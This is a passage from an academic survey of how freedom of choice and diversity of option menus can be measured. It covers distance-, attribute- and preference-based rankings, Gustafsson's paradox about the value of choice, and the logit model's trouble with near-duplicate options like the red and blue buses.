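Bossert and colleagues present the result as a further justification of Weitzman's approach, because they believe that the procedure and his formula always give the same total. The totals agree for menus of up to three options, but not for all menus of four. Suppose two cars are 1 apart. The first is 2 from a bus and 5 from a train, the second is 2.5 from the bus and 4 from the train, and the bus and the train are 3 apart. The procedure removes the first car, because it is closer to the bus, and the total is 1 + 2.5 + 4 = 7.5. Weitzman's formula removes the second car instead, which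 gives a larger total of 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. The axioms therefore support Weitzman's formula only where the two totals agree, as they do for the red car, the blue car and the train.

### Attributes instead of distances

Nehring and Puppe start from what options have in common. In their theory, the diversity of a set is the total weight of all the attributes that at least one of its members has. An attribute counts once, however many options share it. Give "car" a weight of 0.9, "red" and "blue" 0.1 each, and "train" 1. The menus then score as follows:

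- {red car}, {blue car} and {train} each score 1.
- {red car, blue car} scores 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1.
- {red car, train} scores 0.9 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.
- All three score 2.1.

The blue car adds only "blue" to the red car, whereas the train adds all of its attributes. If we define the distance from one option to another as the weight of the attributes that only the first has, these weights give the distances in the running example. Each score is 1 higher than Weitzman's.

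The counting rule is the special case in which the only attributes with any weight are "being this red car", "being this blue car" and "being this train", each with a weight of 1. A menu's score is then its number of options, so counting options means treating them as sharing nothing that matters. If only "car" and "train" have weight, and each has a weight of 1, the score is the number of groups of similar options.

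Unlike Weitzman's formula, this measure always satisfies submodularity, because a new option adds only the weight of the attributes that nothing else on the menu has, and enlarging the menu can remove attributes from that list but never add any. No-choice indifference holds only if every option has the same total weight. The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x under the same condition.

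An example adapted from Dowden shows why each option should have the same total weight. Suppose one smartphone has five functions, a second has four of these and one other, and a watch only tells the time, as both phones also do. If each function has a weight of 1, the two phones together score 6 and the first phone and the watch score 5, though the phone and the watch are surely more different. Dowden uses such cases to distinguish the diversity of a set of things from the diversity of their features. For a measure of freedom of choice, no-choice indifference corrects the scores by requiring the watch to have the same total weight as a phone. The watch therefore needs another 4 for being a watch, which raises the score of the first phone and the watch to 9.

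Attributes can also include information that distances between pairs of options leave out. The table simplifies an example from Nehring and Puppe and restates it with five cars.

| Car | Colour | Fuel | Gearbox | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Petrol | Manual | Three |
| B | Red | Petrol | Automatic | Five |
| C | Blue | Petrol | Automatic | Three |
| D | Red | Electric | Automatic | Three |
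| E | Blue | Petrol | Manual | Five |

One dealer offers A, B, C and D, and another offers A, B, C and E. On both menus, any two cars differ in exactly two features, so a measure based only on distances must treat the menus as equally diverse. But the first dealer offers both versions of every feature, while the second has no electric car. If each entry in the table is an attribute with a weight of 1, the first menu scores 8 and the second 7.

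Nehring and Puppe (2003) show that distances are enough to determine the diversity of any set in two simpler cases. In the first, the attributes form a hierarchy, meaning that whenever two attributes overlap, one contains the other. In the second, the options form a line and every attribute covers an unbroken stretch of it. The attributes of the two cars and the train form a hierarchy, because "car" covers both cars and each colour covers one of them.

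Adding a red train and a blue train would break the hierarchy, since "red" would then cover one car and one train. Suppose "car" and "train" now have a weight of 0.9 each, and "red" and "blue" 0.1 each. The menu {red car, blue train} has all four attributes and scores 2, so adding a blue car contributes nothing. But it would add something for a football fan who needs a car for the match and whose team plays in blue. We can account for this by giving some weight to the combination "blue car". Nehring and Puppe think such combinations are natural, and suggest that whenever two attributes are relevant, their combination should be allowed to matter too.

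### How far a chooser has to compromise

Gustafsson (2010), in *Freedom of Choice and Expected Compromise*, measures a menu's freedom of choice by the expected distance between an option picked at random from those a person might have been offered and the most similar option on the menu. This distance is how far she would have to compromise on average, and a smaller distance means more freedom of choice. An added option increases freedom to the extent that it is closer to some possible options than anything already on the menu.

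Suppose the only possible options are the two cars and the train, and a traveller is equally likely to want each one. If she has both cars, she has to compromise only when she wants the train, so her expected compromise is (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.33. If she has the red car and the train, she has to compromise only when she wants the blue car, so her expected compromise is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. The red car and the train therefore offer much more freedom than the two cars.

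Now suppose the possible options are a hundred colours of car, each 0.1 from every other, and one train, which is 1 from every car. The expected compromise is (98 × 0.1 + 1)/101, or about 0.107, with the red car and the blue car, and (99 × 0.1)/101, or about 0.098, with the red car and the train. The menu with the train still has the lower expected compromise, but the difference has shrunk from 0.3 to less than 0.01, although neither menu has changed. It has shrunk because dividing cars into more colours has made the train only one of 101 possible options.

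Comparisons between other menus can reverse when more colours of car are added to the list of possible options. Suppose one traveller can only take a red car, while another can choose between a train and a bicycle, a new option at a distance of 1 from everything else. If the list has just one colour of car, the traveller with a choice has more freedom, with an expected compromise of 1/3 against 2/3. If the list has three colours, the figures are 3/5 for the train and the bicycle and 2.2/5 for the red car. The traveller with no choice now has more freedom of choice than the one with two quite different options, because the measure still depends on counting options, though now those on the list rather than those on the menu.

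No-choice indifference fails for the same reason. In the original universe of three options, the red car alone has an expected compromise of 0.37 and the train alone 0.67, because the red car resembles the blue car. This is especially awkward for Gustafsson, who later defended no-choice indifference.

The probabilities do not have to be uniform. We could give the train half of the probability and divide the other half among the hundred colours. The red car and the train then score 0.5 higher than the two cars, and this difference hardly changes if the manufacturer introduces more colours. But this works because we first sorted the possible options into cars and trains, which required a judgement about which differences matter. Gustafsson also has a version that accounts for how valuable the possible options are, which requires further judgements.

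### Cote's overlapping hills

Cote avoids listing the possible options by placing those on the menu in a space where the straight-line distance between any two equals their dissimilarity. Each option gets a bell-shaped hill centered on it. The menu's diversity is the volume under the surface formed by taking the highest hill at each point. Cote compares this surface to an elastic sheet with pegs pushed up beneath it. Two pegs close together raise hardly more of the sheet than one does, while two far apart raise nearly twice as much.

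The height of an option's hill at some point represents how well the option would substitute for another located there. For example, having one apple is almost as good as having the next apple in the bowl. A diverse menu therefore offers good substitutes for a wide range of options, including many that are not on it.

An option's hill has height e^(−t²) at distance t from the option. If we set the volume under one hill to 1, two options a distance t apart score 1 + erf(t/2), where erf is the error function from statistics, which rises from 0 towards 1. The table compares the results with those of the other measures, taking Gustafsson's universe to be the two cars and the train. In his column, a lower number means more freedom.

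| Menu | Weitzman | Nehring and Puppe | Gustafsson | Cote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Train | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Red car, blue car | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| Red car, train | 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 1.52 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.56 |

Cote shows that every new option increases diversity under his measure, but an option almost identical to an existing one adds almost nothing. Moving an option away from the rest of the menu also increases diversity, and the measure depends only on the options' positions relative to one another. To illustrate near-identical options, he uses Robert Sugden's example of an airline passenger who may choose one of three cans of the same beer. The cans differ in serial number and position on the tray, so she has some choice, but far less than a passenger offered beer, wine or water.

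Cote's measure also handles padding with similar options better than the others. A hundred colours of car, all 0.1 apart, score about 1.28, still less than a car and a train. Weitzman's formula gives 9.9 to the hundred colours and 1 to the car and train. If the shades lie along a spectrum 0.1 long, Cote's score cannot exceed 1.06, however many there are.

These results depend on the unit of distance. If we multiply every distance by 100, as when switching from metres to centimetres, the cars are 10 apart and the train is 100 from each. The hills then barely overlap, so the score is almost exactly the number of options, and three colours of car outrank a car and a train. If we divide the distances by 100 instead, every menu in the table scores close to 1. So Cote's measure fails Dowden's condition about units unless we adjust the width of the hills to match. To set that width, someone has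 to decide how far apart two options must be before they stop being substitutes.

It may also be impossible to place the options in a space. One of Cote's suggestions is to measure the dissimilarity of two options by the probability that a person would not be indifferent between them. Suppose half of all travellers care only about colour and the other half only about whether they go by car or by train. The red car and the blue train are then 1 apart, and the blue car is 0.5 from each, so it must lie exactly halfway between them. The red train must lie at the same point for the same reason. But nobody is indifferent between the blue car and the red train, so they should be 1 apart. Taking the square root of each probability solves the problem in this case, since the four options then form the corners of a square, but it also changes how much each option adds.

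### Where the numbers come from

DNA divergence, which biologists can measure, is a fairly natural source of distances between species, but it isn't available for cars and trains. In *What to Preserve*, Weitzman applied his theory to the conservation of cranes, though he describes this mainly as a parable about method. He also says that the problem of preserving diversity is ill defined until someone specifies the value of diversity. Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists could supply exact attribute weights for species, just as they doubt that biologists could supply exact distances.

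There can be even more attribute weights to specify than distances, because any set of options could in principle be an attribute. Ten options have 45 distances but 1,023 possible attributes. Four yes-or-no features, such as those of the five cars, give 16 possible cars and 65,535 possible attributes. Nehring and Puppe show how to reduce this number. If every relevant attribute is a combination of features, such as "red and electric", there are only 81. If the weight of a combination is also the product of the weights for its separate features, 12 numbers are enough.

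Someone still has to choose the 12 numbers. In principle, we can calculate them from the values of menus. In the running example, the weight of "car" equals the value of {red car, train} plus the value of {blue car, train}, minus the value of the menu with all three options and the value of the train alone, which gives 2 + 2 − 2.1 − 1 = 0.9. But a person who already knows the value of every menu doesn't need the weights, except perhaps to check that her judgements fit the theory, which rules out negative weights.

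Nehring and Puppe also explain how the weights could come from a person's preferences between gambles over sets of options. The weights would then reflect how much that person values different kinds of variety. In practice, the analyst often picks the attributes. For example, Ammann et al. used the theory in 2025 to measure the diversity of a set of preferences, and one attribute they suggested was ranking a particular alternative first.

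Carter and Garnett both hold that judgements of dissimilarity presuppose a view about which differences matter. Cote replies that his measures are neutral because they rest on descriptive facts, either about people's preferences or about how much a world in which someone takes one option differs from a world in which she takes the other. He thinks that defining dissimilarity in either way requires a judgement about what dissimilarity is, not about what is good.

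He is right that we can find out how many people care about the colour of a car without approving or disapproving of them. But his sources can give opposite answers. Suppose someone may choose one of two lottery tickets, one of which will win millions. The world in which she takes the winning ticket is very different from the one in which she takes the other, but she is indifferent because she doesn't know which ticket will win. A family choosing between a black hearse and a red one has a strong preference, though the two worlds are physically almost the same. Choosing between the sources requires deciding which kind of difference matters to freedom of choice, and we can't settle that from the facts about preferences and worlds. Nehring and Puppe likewise mention an argument by the economist Stefan Baumgärtner that measuring diversity presupposes some form of value judgement.

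How closely people must agree on the weights depends on which complaint about counting we want to meet. Suppose every option has the same total weight, as no-choice indifference requires, and a car's weight is divided between "car" and its colour. The menu {red car, train} then beats {red car, blue car} by the weight of "car", so people need only agree that this weight is positive. Meeting the padding complaint requires much more agreement. If "car" has a weight of 0.9 and each colour 0.1, cars in twelve colours are enough to outrank a car and a train. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, it takes 102 colours.

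## Letting preferences decide which options are distinct

Measures based on distances or attributes need someone to say how different the options are. Another way to handle the two cars and the train is to look at what people want. Sen favours this approach because he thinks Pattanaik and Xu were wrong to leave preferences out of the ranking. *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (Sen 1990) replied to their paper in the same issue of the journal, and Foster discusses an example based on that reply. One menu has three options that anyone would find great, terrific and wonderful, and another has three that anyone would find bad, awful and dismal. Counting options ranks the two menus equally.

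In a 1991 paper that Gustafsson quotes, Sen makes a similar point about menus with one option. Suppose you would choose to read Shakespeare's *Cymbeline* on Sunday. Someone might order you to read it, or order you to read a matinee idol's reminiscences instead. You lose freedom either way, but Sen finds it absurd to call you "equally unfree" in both cases. Gustafsson, who defends no-choice indifference, thinks Sen must mean a broader kind of freedom that includes living the life you would choose.

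### One person's preferences

The simplest way to use preferences is to rank menus by indirect utility, the value of the best option. Suppose a traveller would rather drive than take a train and doesn't care about colour. If she already has a red car, adding a blue one doesn't increase the menu's value, which seems about right. But adding a train doesn't either, because she would never take it. The menus {red car, blue car} and {red car, train} therefore tie, just as they did when we counted options. A traveller who prefers trains ranks {red car, train} higher, but only because it includes the train, and the red car adds nothing to its value for her.

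Sen's 1991 paper also contains a ranking that depends on more than the best option. As Foster explains it, menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if we can pair each option on B with its own option on A, one that the chooser likes at least as much. For the traveller who prefers trains, {red car, train} ranks above {red car, blue car}, since we can pair the red car with itself and the blue car with the train, and no pairing works in the other direction. For the same reason, the ranking wrongly puts {green train, yellow train} above {green train, red car}. It depends on how good the options are but not on how they differ, and because it satisfies independence, it had to get one of these two comparisons wrong.

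Combining indirect utility with the number of options, as several rankings in Foster's survey do, doesn't distinguish the driver's two menus. Their best options are equally good and they have the same number of options, so they tie under any such combination.

### Preferences a person might have

A driver might value a train she never takes because she could have wanted to take it. Several economists therefore rank menus by potential preferences. Puppe and Xu mention in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* that these could be one person's different points of view, the preferences of everyone in her society, or all the preferences that a reasonable person might hold.

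Jones and Sugden used the last of these in 1982 to distinguish significant options from insignificant ones. Adding an option to a menu gives a person more valuable freedom of choice if and only if she could reasonably prefer it to everything already there. A train is a significant addition to a red car. A blue car is too, if anyone could reasonably prefer blue, and the test cannot show that it matters less than the train.

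Pattanaik and Xu developed a similar idea in 1998. As Bervoets and Gravel describe one of their rules, it counts only the options that are best on the menu under at least one potential preference. A car with failing brakes no longer adds anything to a menu that has a sound one. To see what happens to the original example, suppose there are just two potential preferences:

- Car first: either car, whatever its colour, is better than the train.
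- Train first: the train is better than either car.

On {red car, train}, the red car is best under the car-first preference and the train is best under the train-first preference, so the menu scores 2. On {red car, blue car}, the two cars tie for best under both preferences, so both count and this menu also scores 2. Pattanaik and Xu's ranking now uses preferences, but the two menus still tie. Oddly, the blue car counts in full because nobody cares about colour, so no preference ranks the red car above it.

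Puppe and Xu call an option in a menu essential if removing it would reduce the freedom the menu offers. To compare two menus, they combine them and count how many essential options of the combined menu each one contains. If essential options are those that are best under some potential preference, all three vehicles are essential in {red car, blue car, train}. Each two-option menu contains two of them, so the menus tie again.

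They notice that indifference creates a difficulty, because if two options are equally good under every potential preference, removing either one should not reduce freedom of choice. They respond by admitting only preferences without ties, and show that this doesn't change the resulting list of essential options. For the cars, this means replacing the car-first preference with two preferences, one ranking red above blue and the other blue above red. The blue car then counts because somebody prefers it, but this changes the original example, in which nobody did.

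Suppose we instead call an option essential only when removing it would take away the best option under some preference. In the combined menu, the train is essential and neither car is, because either car can always replace the other. This puts {red car, train} above {red car, blue car}, by one essential option to none. But it also puts {train} above {red car, blue car}, although {train} ties with {red car}, so adding a blue car lowers the menu's rank relative to {train}. Puppe and Xu rule out such cases with an axiom that every menu has at least one essential option. Under this definition, {red car, blue car} has none.

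Their rule can also produce a cycle. Their abstract example can be illustrated with a sound car, three cars with different faults, a train and a bicycle. Everyone prefers the sound car to the faulty ones, but people disagree about every other comparison, including which fault is worst.

- The three faulty cars rank above the train and the bicycle, by 3 to 2.
- The train and the bicycle rank above the sound car, by 2 to 1.
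- The sound car ranks above the three faulty cars, by 1 to 0.

Another rule, which Pattanaik and Xu characterised in 1998, produces the same circle. It counts an option only if that option would also be best for someone when added to the other menu.

Puppe and Xu acknowledge that their ranking leaves out information about similarity. They trace this mainly to an innocent-sounding axiom that inessential options never affect how two menus compare.

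### Effective freedom

Foster ranks menus by their best options instead of by counting options, and calls this ranking effective freedom. Menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if A's best option is at least as good as B's under every potential preference. A offers more freedom if its best option is also better than B's under at least one of those preferences.

This gives the right answer about the cars. Under the car-first preference, {red car, train} and {red car, blue car} are equally good, since both include a car. Under the train-first preference, {red car, train} is better, so it offers more freedom. The two cars offer the same freedom as either car alone, and so would cars in a hundred shades. A train and a car also offer more freedom than two trains. Effective freedom can get both comparisons right because it does not satisfy independence.

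Under this ranking, the original argument also fails at its first step, because {train} and {blue car} do not tie. One of the two potential preferences places the train above the blue car and the other places it below, and Foster leaves such menus unranked.

An option that nobody likes best adds no freedom, even if it is very different from the others. Foster's example is Kamala, a Bollywood fan who sometimes wants dance scenes and sometimes wants fights. She can choose a film that is mostly dancing, one that is mostly fighting or one that has a bit of both. Whatever her mood, she prefers one of the first two, so the balanced film adds no effective freedom. Moderate political opinions also added nothing when we ranked menus by their most extreme options, but here we can fix the problem by including the preferences of people who like the middle best.

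Sen argued that the right ranking of menus also depends on when people learn what they want. In a case like his, suppose Kamala has to choose a film before she knows her mood. The dance film is worth 5 to her in one mood and −5 in the other, the fight film −3 and 3, and the balanced film 0 in both. Adding the balanced film to the menu raises the value she can guarantee herself from −3 to 0. Effective freedom assumes instead that people learn what they want after getting the menu but before choosing from it.

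Admitting one more person's preferences can overturn the result about the cars. Suppose she likes the blue car best, then the red car, then the train. {Red car, blue car} is better under her preference, but {red car, train} is still better under the train-first preference, so the two menus become incomparable. It doesn't matter how slightly she prefers blue, or how many people would much rather have a train. If we admit every possible preference, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only when it contains all of the other's options.

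Foster suggests filling the gaps by counting all the possible options that each menu effectively includes. A menu effectively includes an option if, under every potential preference, something on the menu is at least as good. With the two original preferences, {red car, train} effectively includes the blue car and scores 3, while {red car, blue car} scores 2. But if we add the person who prefers blue, {red car, train} no longer effectively includes the blue car, so the two menus tie again, at 2. Even with only the two original preferences, {red car} scores 2 and {train} scores 1, because the red car has a near-duplicate on the list of possible options. Gustafsson's measure of expected compromise had the same problem.

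### Adding probabilities

In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each potential preference a probability and a utility function. A menu's freedom is then the expected utility of choosing the best option under whichever preference arises. Foster shows that this measure agrees with effective freedom whenever effective freedom can rank two menus and every preference has some chance of arising. He also shows that a comparison between two menus holds for every set of probabilities exactly when effective freedom supports it.

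Suppose a traveller is equally likely to have the car-first or the train-first preference, and that her preferred kind of transport is worth 1 and the other 0. Then {red car, blue car} scores 0.5 and {red car, train} scores 1. Now suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for car-first, 0.1 for blue-first and 0.5 for train-first. To someone with the blue-first preference, a blue car is worth 1, a red car 0.9 and a train 0. The table compares the rules.

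| Rule | Menu | Car first and train first | Blue first added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options best under some preference | Red car, blue car | 2 | 2 |
| | Red car, train | 2 | 2 |
| Effective freedom | Red car, blue car | Less | Incomparable |
| | Red car, train | More | Incomparable |
| Options effectively included | Red car, blue car | 2 | 2 |
| | Red car, train | 3 | 2 |
| Expected utility | Red car, blue car | 0.5 | 0.5 |
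| | Red car, train | 1 | 0.99 |

Arrow's measure is the only one here that can treat a second colour as a small addition. Once the blue-first preference is admitted, the red car alone scores 0.49, so the blue car adds 0.01 and the train adds 0.5. Adding many more shades doesn't raise the score much either. If the people who care about colour have a hundred favourite shades between them but still get 0.9 from any other shade, a menu with every shade scores only 0.5.

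These good results depend on the size of the utilities, which a preference does not determine. Suppose we multiply the blue-first utilities by 100. The person still likes blue best, then red, then the train, and still likes red nine-tenths as much as blue. Yet {red car, blue car} now scores 10.4 and {red car, train} scores 9.9. To prevent this, we have to compare how much is at stake for someone who cares about colour and for someone who cares about trains.

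Ignorance about preferences can lead back to the counting rule. Foster supposes that every possible preference is equally likely and that an option's utility is the number of options it equals or beats, including itself. With three options and no ties, any single option has an expected utility of 2, any two have about 2.67 and all three have 3. These values depend only on the number of options, not on which ones are cars. The assumption makes a ranking that puts a train between the red and blue cars as likely as any ranking that keeps the cars together, so it discards the information that made the cars near-duplicates.

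### Using preferences and differences together

Bervoets and Gravel combine potential preferences with their ordering of how dissimilar the options are. They first keep only the options that are best under at least one potential preference, then rank menus by the most dissimilar pair among those options.

Both cars remain after the first step, as do the red car and the train. Since a car and a train are more dissimilar than two cars, {red car, train} ranks higher, and a person's preference for blue doesn't change this. An option that nobody would choose, such as being beheaded at dawn, makes no difference to the ranking, however much it differs from the other options.

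But adding a good option can reduce freedom under this rule. Suppose a traveller with a car and a train gains a free helicopter that everyone prefers to both. Only the helicopter remains after the first step, so her menu ranks no higher than a menu with one option. Pattanaik and Xu's count of best options has the same problem, since it falls from 2 to 1. Bervoets and Gravel consider this a real limit on the usefulness of both rules.

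A more recent proposal avoids this. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe each option by how well a person would do on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. They call a menu of such options a capability set, following Sen. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. An option adds nothing to a menu if another option on the menu dominates or duplicates it. For example, being able to hop to work adds nothing if you can walk.

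To score menu A, they take the region D(A) of all points that some option on A equals or dominates, and add up a value for every point in it:

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, over all points a in D(A).

Here v(a) is how much the person values point a, and φ sets how much weight high values get. If φ is constant, the score is a multiple of the region's size. For example, suppose we rate ways of travelling by speed and comfort, giving a car of any colour (8, 4) and a train (4, 8). If φ is 1, the two cars cover an area of 32, and the car and the train cover 48. A hundred cars with speeds between 7.9 and 8 and comfort between 4 and 4.1 would cover at most 32.8. Adding the helicopter could only enlarge the region.

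Fayard and colleagues illustrate the choice of φ with three menus, taking v to be the sum of the two ratings.

| Options on the menu | φ = √v | φ = v | φ = v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) | 74.0 | 195 | 1,540 |
| (1, 8), (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1) | 84.0 | 204 | 1,302 |
| (2, 10), (5, 5) | 83.5 | 210 | 1,476 |

Each menu ranks first in one column. They interpret a φ that favours high values as concern for what freedom can achieve, and a φ that gives more weight to low values as concern for freedom for its own sake. But when φ = v², a menu with one option ranks above a menu with eight, none of which dominates another, so this measure doesn't reflect freedom of choice alone.

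The method also depends on the list of dimensions. Colour isn't on the list for travel, so by this method the football fan from the earlier example gains nothing from a car in her team's colour. We could add a dimension for loyalty to the team, but first we would have to decide that loyalty is part of welfare.

### A paradox about the value of choice

Each of these rules gives up something that seems obvious about freedom, and Gustafsson argues that this is unavoidable if freedom of choice has value for its own sake. His example is a person who can buy insurance, go without it, or get it free. A rational person may prefer buying insurance to going without it, or the reverse, but any rational person prefers free insurance to both.

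1. Going from {free} to {buy, skip, free} adds only options that no rational person would choose, so the value of her freedom of choice does not rise.
2. Adding options never lowers this value, so {free} and {buy, skip, free} are equal. For the same reason, {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}.
3. {Buy, skip} is better than {buy}, because rational people can disagree about which option to take.
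4. By transitivity, {free} is better than {buy}. But no-choice indifference, applied to the value of freedom of choice, rules this out.

The argument is related to a theorem that Jones and Sugden published in 1982. Their example is a prisoner who can stay in his cell or walk out and be shot. Being able to stay is a significant addition to {get shot}, so {stay, get shot} is better than {get shot}. {Get shot} is equal to {stay} by no-choice indifference, so {stay, get shot} is also better than {stay}, even though being able to get shot is not a significant addition to {stay}. The table compares the conditions of the two theorems.

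| Subject | Gustafsson | Jones and Sugden |
|---|---|---|
| Options worth having | {x, y} is better than {x} if one may rationally prefer either | Adding an option is an improvement if one may rationally prefer it to everything on the menu |
| Options not worth having | Adding options is no improvement if reason requires preferring one option already there to all of them | Adding an option is no improvement if one may not rationally prefer it to everything on the menu |
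| Larger menus | Adding options never makes things worse | No such condition |
| One-option menus | None is better than another | All are equal |
| Transitivity | Required | Required |
| Cases that must exist | Two options that one may rank either way, and a third that one must prefer to both | Two options, one of which one must prefer to the other |

Gustafsson made the first condition weaker because he thinks the prisoner case can be explained another way. Letting the prisoner stay in his cell is clearly better than having him shot, but this could be because the outcome is better for him, not because he has more valuable freedom of choice. In the insurance case, the corresponding step compares two options that people can reasonably rank either way. With the weaker condition, Gustafsson needs an extra condition about larger menus and a more complex example.

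If the rankings are read as claims about the value of freedom of choice, they avoid the paradox at different points. Counting options ranks {buy, skip, free} above {free}. Counting only the options that are best for someone ranks {buy, skip} above {buy, skip, free}, as does Bervoets and Gravel's combined rule. Effective freedom and Arrow's measure rank {free} above {buy}, as Sen would.

Gustafsson defends each condition. He answers the view that it is good to have more options to turn down by imagining an employer who lets an employee keep her salary or cut it to any lower amount. She has more to say no to, but it is hard to see any value in that. He answers the view that free insurance could spoil a valuable choice by supposing that everyone prefers the insurance only very slightly to their favourite of the other two options. On that view, removing the insurance would greatly increase the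 value of their freedom of choice and leave them barely worse off, so we ought to remove it, which seems wrong.

Gustafsson's argument also uses near-duplicates. Suppose a person can get free insurance from any of three policies that differ only in ways no rational person cares about. Gustafsson thinks the two extra policies add no value. He argues that replacing them with two worse options, paid insurance and no insurance, can't add value either. Someone could object that the replacements make the menu more diverse. He answers, using the theory that diversity depends on attributes, that free insurance already has the two attributes that matter, safety and no cost. This answer works for insurance, but it fails when we replace a second red car with a bicycle everybody likes less, because the bicycle has attributes that no car has.

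Jones and Sugden drew a milder lesson from their theorem. They think each of its conditions seems true because we shift between two meanings of "the value of choice". It can mean the range of reasonable preferences a menu can satisfy, or the scope the menu gives for making significant choices. Sugden illustrated the difference in 1998 with dental operations. A patient choosing between a painful operation and one with side effects faces a serious decision. If she can also have an operation with neither, the menu satisfies more preferences but leaves her little to decide.

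Gustafsson replies that the conditions should also hold for an overall value that takes both meanings into account, but this is not obvious. If the overall value is the sum of the two, adding the third operation could raise one and lower the other by more, so a larger menu could be worse. His example of the slight preference makes this result uncomfortable, but someone who values serious decisions for their own sake could accept it. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has only instrumental value.

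### The amount of freedom or its value

Carter's objection about confusing the amount of freedom with its value seems to apply to all these rules. A person's actual preferences are an especially poor guide to the amount, because they can adapt to what she can get. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes the medical schools, and who then comes to prefer farming. Costella applies Puppe and Xu's rule, counting as essential whatever Bob likes best, and finds that the closure reduced his freedom by his old preferences but made no difference by his new ones.

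Reasonable preferences avoid this, since wanting to be a doctor is still reasonable after the ban. But people disagree about what is reasonable. The philosopher Constanze Binder proposed working it out from a person's own deeper values. Costella objects that people may not know how the options rank under each of their values, and that outsiders would find this even harder to discover. Costella argues instead that actual preferences can still show whether an option helps a person express herself, which requires having other options to reject. Choosing a job can be self-expressive, and so can choosing the colour of one's curtains. Preferences may therefore still serve as evidence, but Costella is explicit that they are evidence of a value that freedom has.

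The objection applies to some rules more than others. Suppose the prices of a red car and a train ticket both fall by half. The traveller still chooses between the same car and the same train. Effective freedom increases, because everyone prefers the cheaper versions, and so does the score on Arrow's measure. Foster can accept this, since he set out to measure people's real opportunities to achieve things, and cheaper travel gives them more. The count of options that are best for someone does not change, and neither does Bervoets and Gravel's ranking, as long as the price cut leaves the car and the train as dissimilar as before.

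We can also use preferences only to identify duplicates, and use some other measure for how much freedom the remaining options offer. Two options are duplicates when every potential preference ranks them equally. This method does not count anyone as freer because her options are good, so it avoids Carter's complaint. But it merges the red car and the blue car only if we exclude every preference about colour. If we include even one slight preference for blue, the cars count as two options again, and we still need to know how different they are.

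## The welfare value of duplicate options in choice models

Economists who forecast how people travel or what they buy face a similar problem. They predict what people will do when a menu gains an option, and estimate what the change is worth. Their standard model gets both wrong when the new option is a near-duplicate of an existing one. To fix the model, they have come to use people's choices to estimate how similar the options are.

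### Luce's axiom and the logit model

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people's choices are partly random but follow a simple rule. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states his choice axiom as

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A).

Here p(a, A) is the probability of choosing option a from menu A, and B is a smaller menu that contains a and lies within A. Under the axiom, this probability is the same as if the chooser first narrowed A down to B and then picked a from B. The axiom also means that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on the menu. If a traveller is twice as likely to drive as to take the train, that ratio stays the same after a bus service opens. Luce proved that, as long as the person has some chance of choosing either option in any pair, each option has a fixed positive value, and the probability of choosing it is its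 share of the total value on the menu.

The economist Daniel McFadden later derived the same formula in a different way. As the Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on his work explains, he assumed that people always choose the option they like best, and that their choices look random only because the analyst knows too little about them. A person's utility from option i is Vᵢ + εᵢ, where Vᵢ is the same for everyone with the same observed characteristics and εᵢ is her own taste, which the analyst cannot see. If the taste terms are independent draws from a distribution called the Gumbel, then

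p(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + … + e^(Vₙ)).

This is the logit model, where Luce's value for option i is e^(Vᵢ). Economists and researchers in other fields still use it extensively (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*).

### Recordings and buses

The economist Gerard Debreu described the problem with near-duplicates in a 1960 review of Luce's book. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) reproduces his example, which involves a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony by the same orchestra under different conductors. A listener picks the Debussy with probability 3/5 when the alternative is either one of the Beethoven recordings, and picks each Beethoven with probability 1/2 when choosing between the two.

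When he can have any of the three recordings, Luce's axiom implies that he picks the Debussy with probability 3/7, since it has a value of 3 and each Beethoven has a value of 2. He prefers the Debussy to either Beethoven, yet he will probably end up with Beethoven because there are two of them. Intuitively, the probability for the Debussy should stay at 3/5 and the two Beethovens should split the rest. According to Kruis and colleagues, comparable experiments have since supported this intuition.

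McFadden made a version with buses famous. In Bierlaire's lecture slides *Nested logit models*, a car and a bus take equally long, so the logit model predicts that half of all travellers drive. Suppose the bus company then paints half of its buses blue, and an analyst lists red buses and blue buses as separate options. All three options have the same V, so the predicted share of drivers falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though only the colour of some buses has changed.

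This resembles the argument about the two cars and the train, but here the mistake is one that anybody can check by counting passengers.

### What a repainted bus is worth

The same mistake carries over into the value of a menu. In 1981 the economists Kenneth Small and Harvey Rosen showed how to measure welfare in models of this kind. For the logit model, the expected utility of a person's best option is the log-sum:

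ln(e^(V₁) + … + e^(Vₙ)) + C.

The constant C is unknown (slides in NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling*, 2014), but it cancels when we take the difference between two menus. Dividing that difference by the marginal utility of income (the utility of one more dollar) converts it into money.

If a menu has n options with the same value V, the log-sum is ln(n × e^V) = V + ln n, leaving out the constant. The log-sum therefore ranks menus of equally good options as the counting rule does. When V is 0, repainting the buses raises the value of the traveller's menu from ln 2 to ln 3, a gain of about 0.41. If a dollar is worth 0.1 units of utility, the repainting is worth about $4 per trip to the average traveller.

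The extra ln n arises because each option has its own independent taste term, and a person chooses the option with the highest total. A single die averages 3.5, but the higher of two dice averages about 4.5. Similarly, a second bus gives each traveller another chance of a high draw, even though someone who likes the red bus would presumably like the blue bus just as much.

The log-sum is a case of Arrow's expected-utility measure, which gave sensible results for cars and trains when the people who wanted a car were happy with any colour. The logit model excludes such preferences because it assumes that tastes for the two colours are unrelated.

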